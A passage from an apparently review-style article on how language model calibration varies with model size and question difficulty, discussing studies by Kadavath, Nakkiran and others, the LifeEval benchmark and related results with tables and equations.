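Accuracy also rose with size, so part of the fall in ECE could have come from higher accuracy alone, with confidence unchanged. Kadavath and colleagues plotted each BIG-bench task's ECE against its accuracy and saw no noticeable correlation. If the models had been equally confident on every task, the tasks with the lowest accuracy would have had the highest ECE. The lack of correlation is therefore evidence that the models were less confident on harder tasks.

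However, the plot could be flat even if there were a hard-easy effect. ECE has no sign, so 10 points of overconfidence on hard tasks and 10 points of underconfidence on easy ones would give the same value. Small tasks also add noise that could hide a moderate correlation, and the tasks differ in subject and number of options as well as in difficulty.

### Where the largest model failed

Good calibration on lettered questions was fragile. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". Accuracy dropped sharply and calibration on that option became much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely. Providing five or twenty solved examples did not remove the bias. In the ordinary format, the model only has to compare concrete options, but to use "none of the above" correctly, it has to judge whether any of them is right.

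They then turned BIG-bench into true/false questions by pairing each question with either its correct answer or a random incorrect one. The largest model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1. A user who acts only on near-certain answers would therefore be relying on the model's least calibrated probabilities.

The model judged its own answers less well than it judged answers from a dataset. Without solved examples, P(True), the probability that the model gives to its answer being true, was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With twenty examples it was reasonably calibrated, and in most tests it improved with model size. Models of every size were better at telling right from wrong among a small model's answers than among a large one's.

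A small model can look calibrated in these tests for a trivial reason. The smaller models got almost every school mathematics, programming and arithmetic question wrong, so they could get a good calibration curve and a low Brier score by reporting a P(True) near zero for every answer. On questions so hard that the small model never succeeds, the larger model can only look worse calibrated, even though it is the only one with both right and wrong answers to tell apart.

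Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before writing an answer, the probability that they would answer correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA and trained an extra output to predict the share that were correct. The larger predictors were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but calibration on other tasks was often poor. The table gives the results for the 52-billion-parameter model. The broader training included every task except GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

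| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

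A predictor trained only on trivia separated the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't very well, but its probabilities were miscalibrated. On the missing-word task, it gave low probabilities throughout and had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Most calibration errors on new tasks were due to underconfidence. On GSM8K, broader training improved calibration but replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

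AUROC on the new tasks generally rose with model size, meaning that larger models' probabilities better separated the questions they could answer from those they could not, even where the probabilities were miscalibrated.

P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for models in general rather than what one model has learned. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right (46% against 41% for one model, 48% against 41% for the other). P(IK) therefore reflects some of what the particular model has learned, but the difference is small, and much of the signal seems to be general difficulty.

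### Sampled answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested open-ended answers because others had already studied multiple choice extensively. They ran more than 650 evaluations on pretrained and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their four datasets were TriviaQA, GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (hard factual questions).

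The model received five solved examples with each question and answered it 50 times. The answers were then grouped by meaning. On the mathematics problems, a program could usually extract and compare the final answers. On the other questions, another language model reduced each answer to a short standard form and decided which forms were equivalent. The largest group was taken as the model's answer, and its share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence.

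Grouping answers by meaning matters more as models grow, because without it a larger model's ability to write a correct answer in many ways can look like uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues tried to identify solvable programming problems from the spread of a model's raw answers. The method worked less well for larger models, which wrote many different programs that were all correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all the pretrained models they tested were well calibrated when answering directly, in a few words or one sentence, and that calibration did not depend significantly on size. They also plotted each model's calibration error against its accuracy, separately for each dataset, and found no correlation. They used accuracy as a proxy for scale because developers rarely publish full training details. Accuracy is a rough proxy, but a strong effect of size should still have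 been visible.

The SimpleQA result is the most informative about hard questions. The models needed low confidence to be calibrated there, and they had it. When a pretrained model has not learned an obscure fact, its 50 samples tend to contain many different names or dates, so the largest group is small. But a model can also repeat one wrong answer 50 times. The benchmark's question selection did not create obvious overconfidence either. The filter was mild, since one wrong answer out of four was enough to keep a question, and a model can often identify an obscure question from its wording.

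Drawing too few samples can also make a model appear a few points overconfident on very hard questions. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over 100 possibilities, so that each has a true probability of 1%. In 50 samples, the most common answer will typically appear three times, giving a measured confidence of 6%.

### Why pretraining might calibrate answers

Nakkiran and colleagues explain their result with a three-step argument. They prove the first step and support the other two by proving weaker claims.

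They start by showing that a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss with a simple change. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions where 70% of its samples agree. On those questions, it could shift probability from every wording of its favourite answer to the other answers until its confidence is 60%. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the average loss per question changes by

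$$-0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}-0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx-0.023$$

The model loses a little on the 60% of questions where its favourite was right and gains more on the other 40%.

In general, let $c$ be the confidence in the favourite answer, and let $y$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A change of this kind multiplies the probability of every wording of the favourite by $e^{\varepsilon\tau(c)}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The function $\tau$ sets the direction and strength of the change at each confidence level, and $\varepsilon$ its overall size. For a very small change,

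$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c-y)\bigr]$$

If the model is calibrated, $y$ averages $c$ at every confidence level, so this derivative is zero for every $\tau$. If the model is miscalibrated at some level, some $\tau$ that acts only at that level makes the derivative negative and lowers the loss. Because the loss is convex in $\varepsilon$, a zero derivative also means that larger changes of the same kind can't lower it. A model is therefore calibrated exactly when no change of this kind lowers its loss.

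The next step is to assume that if a change would lower the loss and the model could easily learn it, the model should already have learned it during pretraining. This is weaker than assuming that the model is as good as it could be, because the model may still lack many facts as long as its probabilities reflect that. Błasiok and colleagues proved a related result for simpler networks, but nobody has proved that the assumption holds for language models.

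The last step concerns what counts as easy. A language model cannot adjust a whole answer at once, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France, and the model should lower its confidence in Paris from 70% to 60%. An answer may begin with "Paris", with "Rome", or with a neutral word such as "The". The right adjustment cuts the probability of "Paris" by a seventh, raises that of "Rome" by a third and leaves "The" alone. In symbols, with $z_i$ as the next token,

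$$\tilde p(z_i)\;\propto\;p(z_i)\,\bigl[1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

where $g_i$ is the chance that the answer will end up meaning Paris if the next token is $z_i$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model which can compute these chances needs only a small additional computation to make the change. It does not need to know the correct answer. It needs to predict which answer it is itself likely to give, before it has written anything.

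Their main prediction is therefore that a pretrained model should be calibrated on a type of question if it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. It should be calibrated on short factual questions, but not on questions whose answers depend on a long calculation that it has not yet done. They make no such prediction for models trained with reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, because those methods do not minimise this loss.

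Size appears nowhere in the argument, because a model can be calibrated and ignorant at once. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the example of a predictor that ignores the preceding text and always reports how often each word occurs in the language. It is perfectly calibrated and almost useless. For any calibrated predictor $q$ of the next token $Y$ from the preceding text $X$, the loss splits into two parts:

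$$L=H(Y\mid X)+I(Y;X\mid q)$$

The term $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The term $I(Y;X\mid q)$ is the information in the preceding text that the model does not use. A larger model can reduce this second term, becoming both more accurate and more confident while its calibration stays the same.

Size could still affect calibration indirectly, because a small model may be worse at predicting its own answers or may not have learned every simple correction.

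### Tests of the explanation

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues directly tested the assumption that pretraining leaves no easy gains, though for single tokens rather than whole answers. They took 45 pretrained models, fitted a two-parameter correction to the probability of each model's most likely next token, and measured the loss on web pages held back from the fitting. The largest improvement was 0.044% of the loss. More flexible corrections to the whole distribution reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. A better correction could still exist, since the fitted ones used only the model's probabilities and not the text.

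ECE for the most likely next token was correspondingly low. It was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was about 0.8 points lower for the 72-billion-parameter model than for the 0.5-billion one (95% interval 0.4 to 0.9), but did not clearly change between 14 and 72 billion parameters. Next-token calibration therefore improves with size in at least one family, though the error is small even for the smallest model. These averages combine predictable and unpredictable tokens from web text, so they are weak evidence about calibration on questions about rare facts.

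Nakkiran and colleagues tested their main prediction with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. They trained one adapter for each combination of five pretrained Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three answer styles on GSM8K (a few words, one sentence, and step-by-step reasoning). Each adapter had to predict, directly from the question, the distribution of final answers the model would reach by itself, with right and wrong answers counting equally.

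The underlying model was well calibrated where the adapter succeeded and poorly calibrated where it failed. The adapter failed on step-by-step answers and on the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers in sentences. The small model's failure suggests that size can matter at the very small end, when the phrasing is complicated enough that the model cannot predict its own answer. These results support the theory, but all fifteen come from one model family and one dataset, and much of the correlation may reflect the difference between step-by-step and direct answers.

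Step-by-step reasoning made pretrained models underconfident, and therefore poorly calibrated, on both mathematics datasets. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but far fewer than 100% of the samples agreed on it. For example, if 20 of 50 solutions reach the right number and the other 30 are spread over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 40%.

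That underconfidence depends partly on the definition. In the example, a solution drawn at random has a 40% chance of being right, so 40% is an accurate forecast for a single solution but too low for the answer chosen by vote. Voting makes the chosen answer more accurate than the individual solutions without changing the share of samples that agree. A study that scored each solution separately could therefore find less underconfidence in the same data.

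Long text may also cause excess uncertainty in a different way. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's average uncertainty while it writes with its average loss on human text. These should be equal:

$$\mathrm{EntCE}=\bigl|H(\hat p)-L(p^{*}\,\|\,\hat p)\bigr|$$

Here $H(\hat p)$ is the entropy of the model's own text and $L$ is its loss on text from the human distribution $p^*$. In pretrained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, entropy was too high and rose as the text grew longer. The proposed explanation is that the model sometimes produces a rare token, which stays in the context and makes everything after it less predictable.

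Larger models barely escaped this problem on ordinary text. In the newer families that Cao and colleagues tested, the error fell roughly as size to the power −0.13 on encyclopedia articles and stories, and to the power −0.35 on computer code. At those rates, a model 144 times larger would have about half the error on text and less than a fifth on code. They trace the difference to how quickly rare items die out in the data. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing a token seen only once in $m$ training tokens falls as

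$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For code, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. For text, $\alpha$ was close to 1, which gives an exponent near zero, because more training text keeps adding new rare items.

Entropy calibration is measured without checking whether answers are correct, so it is not evidence about answer confidence. But when a pretrained model reasons at length, the same build-up of errors could plausibly make its final answers vary more, which would add to the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues observed. Neither group tested this.

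Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that agreement among ten samples remained well calibrated in post-trained models that reasoned at length through science and mathematics problems, including the graduate-level GPQA. They excluded pretrained models from this experiment because those models did not follow the task well enough. For multiple choice, they also asked the model to judge each option separately, rather than scoring one winning answer per question. Their result shows that good calibration does not require predicting the answer in advance. This is consistent with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, who claim only that reasoning can break calibration.

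### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the conflict with earlier work by saying that calibration improves with model size for letter probabilities but not for sampled meanings. This explanation is incomplete. When the answer is a single letter, counting the letters in many samples recovers the letter probabilities, and they describe multiple choice as a special case of their theory. On a lettered question, a model's whole distribution of answers is available at the first token, so the model easily meets the theory's condition about predicting its own answer. By their argument, small models should have been calibrated on lettered questions too.

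The remaining assumption, that no easy gains are left, may fail for small models on this kind of text. To answer a lettered question, a model must link each option's content to an arbitrary label. If a small model has not fully learned the format, its letter probabilities may reflect noise or a preference for certain letters. It will then give the option it picks a probability higher than that option's real chance of being right.

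The trend in calibration with model size that Kadavath and colleagues measured may partly reflect how well models of each size had learned the exam format. This is an inference, but three of their findings fit it: calibration changed with the layout of the options, improved with solved examples, and got worse with an unusual option, even in the largest model.

The small models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested are also newer than those of Kadavath and colleagues, which were trained by 2022. Cao and colleagues found that entropy calibration improved faster with size in newer model families than in older ones. They suspect the cause is changes in the training text, especially a late phase of training on cleaner and less varied material. Such a phase could also teach small models question formats that earlier small models never mastered. Nobody has checked this by running both kinds of test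 on the same old and new models.

Solved examples may explain some of the difference. Nakkiran and colleagues always supplied five, while Kadavath and colleagues tested with and without them. If examples help small models more than large ones, the trend across model sizes will be flatter in a study that always includes them.

The metric is a less likely cause. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE that averages over neighbouring confidence values. Both measure the same kind of error, and neither should create or remove a large trend. Plotting against accuracy instead of parameter count could obscure a small trend, because models of the same size from different families differ in accuracy.

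The two groups also differ over TruthfulQA. Nakkiran and colleagues expect poor calibration on it, because misconceptions are common in training text and a model that imitates that text will repeat them confidently. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration in their larger models when the prompt listed the answer options. A large model may be able to recognise the true answer when it appears beside the popular one. If so, calibration on misleading questions depends heavily on format, and multiple-choice results may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

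### Size and difficulty within one dataset

Larger models could be better calibrated on a dataset's hardest questions even if the whole dataset shows no trend with size. SimpleQA is hard on average, but its facts vary in obscurity, and overconfidence on some could cancel out underconfidence on others within a confidence level. A size trend on the most obscure tenth could therefore go unnoticed. Conversely, the improvement with size on BIG-bench's lettered multiple-choice questions could come mostly from its easier tasks.

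Several studies from 2026 come close to making the missing comparison. Müller and colleagues measured letter probabilities on datasets of increasing difficulty, in pretrained and post-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. ECE was much higher on GPQA and on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K than on MMLU. This conflicts with the encouraging LogiQA result, but the datasets differ in subject and in how much calculation they require. The pretrained models also had to choose a letter without first working through the problem. The study compares datasets and does not show whether the gap narrows as models grow.

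Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by difficulty with one fixed reference model, so each group contained the same tokens at every size. This is the right kind of grouping for comparing calibration across sizes, but they measured how much separately trained copies of a model disagreed. Disagreement shrank with size in every group, but more slowly on difficult tokens. If confidence behaved the same way, the benefits of size would come last on the hardest questions. However, low disagreement doesn't imply good calibration, because all the copies can be wrong with the same confidence.

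*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It keeps only the 780 questions that all three models got right and the 656 that all three got wrong, so their accuracy is identical. Their Brier scores still got worse as size increased, which must come from differences in their confidences. This runs against the usual trend, but three models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences in training. The study acknowledges that its selection also favours very easy and very hard questions.

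*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared five released models and found that how well they evaluated their own confidence did not vary systematically with model size or subject difficulty. Its measure uses the ranking of confidences, so it is closer to discrimination than to calibration. Some of the models, such as GPT-4.1, are post-trained.

The theory does suggest when size should matter within a dataset. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that calibration across several kinds of question is a form of multicalibration, which requires a model to predict its own answers and to tell which kind of question it faces. They apply this to whole datasets, which are easy to tell apart. The same reasoning implies that, within a dataset, a model should be calibrated on hard questions it can recognise as hard, and may be overconfident on hard questions that look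 easy.

Larger models may be better at recognizing which questions they can answer. In the P(IK) experiments, they did this better than smaller models, even on tasks absent from the predictor's training. However, this ability came from additional training, so the confidence of an ordinary pretrained model may not reflect it.

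## Experiments that vary the difficulty of the questions

LifeEval is a life-expectancy test designed by Michael and colleagues. On its hardest level, language models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but their true chance of success was 9.6%. On the easiest level, they stated 80.5%, and their true chance was 92.0%. Their confidence therefore rose by only 46 points from the hardest level to the easiest, while their true chance of success rose by 82. Model size seems to make little difference to this gap. In the only pair of models from the same family, the confidence of the 70-billion-parameter version responded to difficulty barely more than that of the 8-billion-parameter version.

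Other experiments vary difficulty by school level, choice of test or length of a chain of reasoning. Calibration scores are also worse on the harder questions in these experiments, but the drop in accuracy alone could produce most of that pattern. All these experiments use post-trained models, so they don't show how pretrained models would behave.

### How LifeEval sets difficulty

Each of LifeEval's 808 questions gives a person's sex and an age that person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

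The true probability comes from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. For each sex $s$ and age $j$, they give $q_j(s)$, the chance that a person who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. The chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$ is therefore

$$S_i(a,s)=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

The true probability that a guess is correct is the sum of the chances of dying at each age within the radius. Suppose that half of the women who reach 110 die within a year, and half of the survivors die each year after that. For a woman of 110, a guess of 111 with a radius of one year covers deaths at 110, 111 and 112, so it is correct with probability 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. For a woman of 25, deaths are spread over many decades, so the same radius covers only a small share of them.

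The best possible guesses have an average success probability of 56.8%. LifeEval avoids the selection artefact because difficulty comes only from the tables, not from any model's errors. The preregistered plan was to mark each guess as inside or outside the range, but the study instead scored each guess by its true probability.

The prompt also states the radius, which gives the model the information it needs to lower its confidence when the target is harder, such as "within 1 year" rather than "within 20 years".

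### How far confidence follows difficulty

Michael and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's results, with $d$ as the difficulty of a question and $o$ as the model's overconfidence on it:

$$o=\alpha+\beta d$$

A slope $\beta$ of 0 means that overconfidence is the same at every difficulty. If a model makes near-optimal guesses but always states the same confidence, the slope is close to 1, because overconfidence rises by about one point for each point that the true probability falls.

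The slope averaged 0.732 for six chat models and 0.168 for five models marketed as reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Slopes ranged from 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 79.8% and showed almost no response to the radius.

Differences in accuracy can't explain this contrast. The reasoning models' guesses had an average success probability of 54.2% and the chat models' guesses 52.8%, both close to the ceiling of 56.8%, but average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Rounding can't explain it either. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, but rounding to the nearest 5% shifts a figure by at most 2.5 points, and the gap on the hardest level was 25 points.

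Confidence that stays fixed while accuracy falls always produces a slope near 1. But LifeEval's questions, unlike those in an ordinary benchmark, make their difficulty clear, so failing to lower confidence on the harder ones is a real fault in the model's calibration.

### Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters

The two Llama 3.1 chat models are the only pair in the study that clearly differ in size within one family. The last two rows of the table come from the fitted lines, which pass through each model's average.

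| LifeEval result | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 59.9% | 72.0% |
| Mean true probability | 48.4% | 53.5% |
| Overconfidence | +11.5 points | +18.5 points |
| ECE | 0.142 | 0.185 |
| Slope | 0.941 | 0.874 |
| Fitted overconfidence at difficulty 0.1 | about −20 points | about −11 points |
| Fitted overconfidence at difficulty 0.9 | about +56 points | about +59 points |

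The larger model's success probability was only 5 points higher than the smaller model's, but its confidence was 12 points higher. The extra confidence helped on easy questions, where both models were underconfident, but it left the larger model at least as overconfident as the smaller one on hard questions. The fitted values are rough because the true relationship may not be a straight line. The drop in slope is also small enough that it could come entirely from how the quality of the guesses varies with difficulty, rather than from confidence.

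Memorised life tables could distort the comparison, so Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the reasoning in every answer for specific values from the tables. It found clear use of them in 22% of answers and no evidence in 51%. Among the answers with no evidence, the slopes are almost the same, at 0.896 for the smaller Llama and 0.875 for the larger. But the order of the ECEs reverses, to 0.116 for the smaller model and 0.093 for the larger.

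That reversal is weak evidence that the larger model is better calibrated, because the two figures cover different questions. The larger model's 238 remaining questions were much easier, with a mean true probability of 66.3%, against 49.3% for the smaller model's 252. A model that gives a probability of about 74% for every question will have a lower ECE on the easier set.

The same two models also answered four conventional question sets.

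| Question set | Accuracy, 8B → 70B | Confidence, 8B → 70B | Overconfidence, 8B → 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (SciQ) | 91.1% → 95.4% | 94.5% → 94.7% | +3.5 → −0.7 |
| SAT reading | 83.8% → 91.9% | 85.5% → 85.8% | +1.7 → −6.1 |
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 69.3% → 78.6% | 86.0% → 90.6% | +16.7 → +12.0 |
| Law school logic (LSAT) | 33.7% → 38.4% | 88.8% → 89.5% | +55.1 → +51.2 |

On three of the four sets, confidence changed by less than one point, so overconfidence fell almost entirely because accuracy rose. On the logic questions, accuracy hardly rose. Both models' stated confidence was nearly 90%, but more than 60% of their answers were wrong. With only 86 logic questions, the 4-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

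On a fifth set, HaluEval, however, the larger model was better calibrated. The models judged supplied answers instead of writing their own, and 52.1% of those answers were true, so accuracy was the same for every model by design. Mean confidence in the supplied answers fell from 71.2% for the smaller model to 63.7% for the larger, and ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.14. Higher accuracy can't have caused this improvement, but the larger model could have been less willing to endorse any answer, rather than better at recognizing false ones.

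All of these confidence figures are ones the models stated themselves. For the two Llama models and GPT-4o, Michael and colleagues also measured confidence from token probabilities, which were usually higher than the stated confidence and often slightly worse calibrated. They treat this comparison with caution because the models had already named their answer in their reasoning, which raises the probability of the matching letter.

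### What separates reasoning models from chat models

The difference between the two groups is far larger than the difference between the two Llama sizes, but it's not clear that reasoning causes it. The chat models also wrote out brief reasoning before each guess. The groups differ in developer, release date, training and probably size, and the labels are doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash is labeled a chat model, but its slope was 0.192 and it answered 96.5% of the logic questions correctly, in line with the best reasoning models. Without it, the chat models' average slope would be 0.839. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 are labeled reasoning models, but they answered only 42% and 45% of the logic questions correctly, so they may have run without their extended reasoning mode. Their slopes were still low, at 0.180 and 0.327.

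DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because R1 and the chat model V3 were built on the same pretrained model. The slope was 0.053 for R1 and 0.782 for V3. The difference must therefore come from post-training or from how the models generated their answers. One possible cause is recall of actuarial tables. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 537 of R1's 751 answers as clearly using specific actuarial values, against 5 of V3's. A model that recalls the tables can add up the probabilities instead of estimating its own confidence.

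Recall is not necessary for a low slope. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a low slope even though only one of its 751 answers showed clear use of the tables. R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 gave too few answers with no sign of the tables (45, 35 and 36) to tell whether their slopes would be low without recall. o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412 when only those 36 answers were counted.

A model with a low slope on LifeEval also may not have confidence that follows difficulty on other datasets. OpenAI's o3 had an ECE of only 0.029 on LifeEval, but its mean confidence on the four conventional sets stayed between 76% and 83% and was lowest on SAT reading, where o3 was right 97.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 95.7% confidence in the HaluEval answers, nearly half of which were false.

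Such differences are unsurprising, because LifeEval questions are hard due to chance rather than missing knowledge, and the difficulty of each question is visible from the prompt. The difficulty of a question about an obscure fact or a complex proof may not be. Failure to lower confidence on harder LifeEval questions is therefore a reason to worry about a model's calibration on other tasks, but success is much weaker evidence that the model will be well calibrated on them.

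Training a model for calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily remove the pattern either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model trained this way was still underconfident on the easier mathematics test MATH-500 and overconfident by 23 points on the harder MinervaMath.

### School, college and expert questions

Psychologists usually vary difficulty with quizzes, and in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) did the same with language models. They gave the models physics, chemistry and biology questions in groups of ten, taking high-school and college questions from MMLU and expert questions from GPQA. They compared the results with human data from Moore and Healy (2008).

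The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. However, the original human quizzes were not available, so the people and the models answered different questions, which may partly explain the gap.

Education level is an imperfect measure of how difficult questions are for models. Llama 3 70B, for example, answered 90% of the biology questions correctly at both high-school and college level. The difference in difficulty between college and expert questions is clearer, but the expert questions come from a different dataset.

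In one version of the test, the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. Xu and colleagues ran this version on the 8 and 70 billion parameter Llama 3 models, so we can compare the effect of size on easier and harder questions. ECE is in percentage points.

| Questions | 8B: accuracy | 8B: ECE | 70B: accuracy | 70B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics | 37.3% | 42.7 | 56.7% | 23.3 |
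| High-school chemistry | 47.5% | 33.0 | 65.0% | 15.0 |
| High-school biology | 73.5% | 11.9 | 87.7% | 9.0 |
| Expert physics | 34.4% | 46.7 | 35.6% | 45.6 |
| Expert chemistry | 29.4% | 55.0 | 35.6% | 47.2 |
| Expert biology | 28.6% | 55.7 | 60.0% | 22.9 |

In physics, the larger model's ECE was 19 points lower on high-school questions but only 1 point lower on expert questions. This is the pattern to expect if size improves calibration only where it improves accuracy. Expert biology supports the same reading from the other side. Those questions are hard, but the larger model got more than twice as many right, and its ECE fell by about as much as its accuracy rose. (That set has at most 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

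The confidence figures support the same explanation. The smaller model's mean confidence was between 80% and 86% in all six rows, although its accuracy ranged from 29% to 74%. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus ECE. For the larger model, this gives 80% to 83% in every row except high-school biology. Because confidence varied so little, differences in accuracy alone could produce nearly all of the difference in ECE between easy and hard questions here, and nearly all of the benefit of size.

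On open-ended questions, GPT-4o's confidence rose when the questions were harder. It stated 77% confidence on a sample of 100 Natural Questions, which are real search queries, and got 74% right. On 100 SimpleQA questions, it stated 87% confidence and got 31% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 3 to 56 points, with 43 points of the increase coming from lower accuracy and 10 from higher confidence. Some of the overconfidence may also come from SimpleQA's selection of questions.

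Xu and colleagues then had the model answer the questions in one prompt and, in another, predict its score on the ten questions without answering them. On expert chemistry, this cut GPT-4o's ECE to 16.1 points, from 48.5 with ordinary stated confidence. But on college biology, where Llama 3 70B was 90% accurate, the same change raised that model's ECE from 1.4 to 17.1.

Uniformly lower confidence would have both effects, even if the models were no better at recognizing which questions are hard. Xu and colleagues found a clearly steeper response to difficulty only in GPT-4o. One of their most striking results also contains an error. They report an ECE of 6 points for the new method on SimpleQA, with 25% mean confidence and 36% accuracy, but ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here.

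*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison between people and models by giving both the same questions. Each question is a series of clues that all lead to one answer and gradually become easier. Human teams and models competed live to answer as early as possible, which produced 1,749 records of timing, accuracy and confidence. People were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated. Accuracy alone can't explain this, because with equal confidence the less accurate side would be more overconfident. The design also keeps the subject and answer fixed while difficulty changes, although exactly how much easier each clue makes the question is unknown.

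### From grade-school to competition mathematics

The widest range of calibration errors comes from Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, a study mainly about groups of cooperating models. It includes a calibration analysis of five single models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. ECE ran from 0.018 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set, to 0.899 for Llama 3.1 8B on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Since the two extremes come from different models, they combine a difference in difficulty with a difference between model families. Averages over all five models give a fairer picture of difficulty:

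| Test | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.110 |
| MMLU | 0.215 |
| MATH-500 | 0.359 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.459 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.571 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.632 |

The confidence behind these figures is unusual. Zhao and colleagues computed the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged it over the whole answer to get $H$, and converted it:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+H}$$

A model that is certain of every next token has an average entropy of $H=0$ and a confidence of 1, while $H=1$ gives a confidence of 0.5. Confidence always falls as entropy rises under this formula, but a model with a confidence of 0.5 isn't necessarily right half the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their ECE as a measure of how well entropy and accuracy align. A model can be nearly certain of each word while it writes a wrong solution, because most words in a solution are easy to predict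 from those before them.

Lower accuracy could produce this ranking almost by itself. If a model is overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.899 requires a mean confidence of at least 89.9% and an accuracy of at most 10.1%. Zhao and colleagues also rank the mathematics sets as easy, medium or hard by how often their systems solved them, so they are measuring difficulty by accuracy.

The paper's second measure is the share of answers that are wrong despite below-median entropy. This share rose from 3.0% on GSM8K to 31.5% on AIME 2025, and its correlation with ECE across all combinations of model and test was 0.989. The second measure adds little independent support. Even if entropy were unrelated to correctness, about half of all wrong answers would have below-median entropy, so the share would rise with the error rate.

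Across the five models, parameter count and ECE had a correlation of only −0.25. Zhao and colleagues conclude that how a model is trained matters more than its size. Five models from two families are too few to establish this, and within the Qwen3 family the smallest model was much worse calibrated than the two larger ones. Average ECE on the six tests fell from about 0.47 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.163 for the 4-billion one, but was slightly higher, at 0.191, for the 8-billion one.

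On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require tools such as web search, size made much less difference. The smallest Qwen3 model had an ECE of 0.820, the 8-billion-parameter model 0.751 and a 14-billion-parameter model 0.745. If the largest was overconfident throughout, it completed at most about a quarter of the tasks correctly, so high calibration error again accompanied low accuracy.

### Longer chains of reasoning

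A program can also generate easy and hard versions of the same kind of problem, which avoids the changes of subject and format that complicate comparisons between datasets. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) did this for defeasible reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. A problem might begin with the rule that tools are generally made of titanium and the fact that a Zibber is a tool. If a later message adds that Zibbers are an exception, the model should withdraw its conclusion that a Zibber is made of titanium. Invented words prevent the model from relying on memory, and an algorithm works out the right answer ("yes", "no" or "unknown") after each message.

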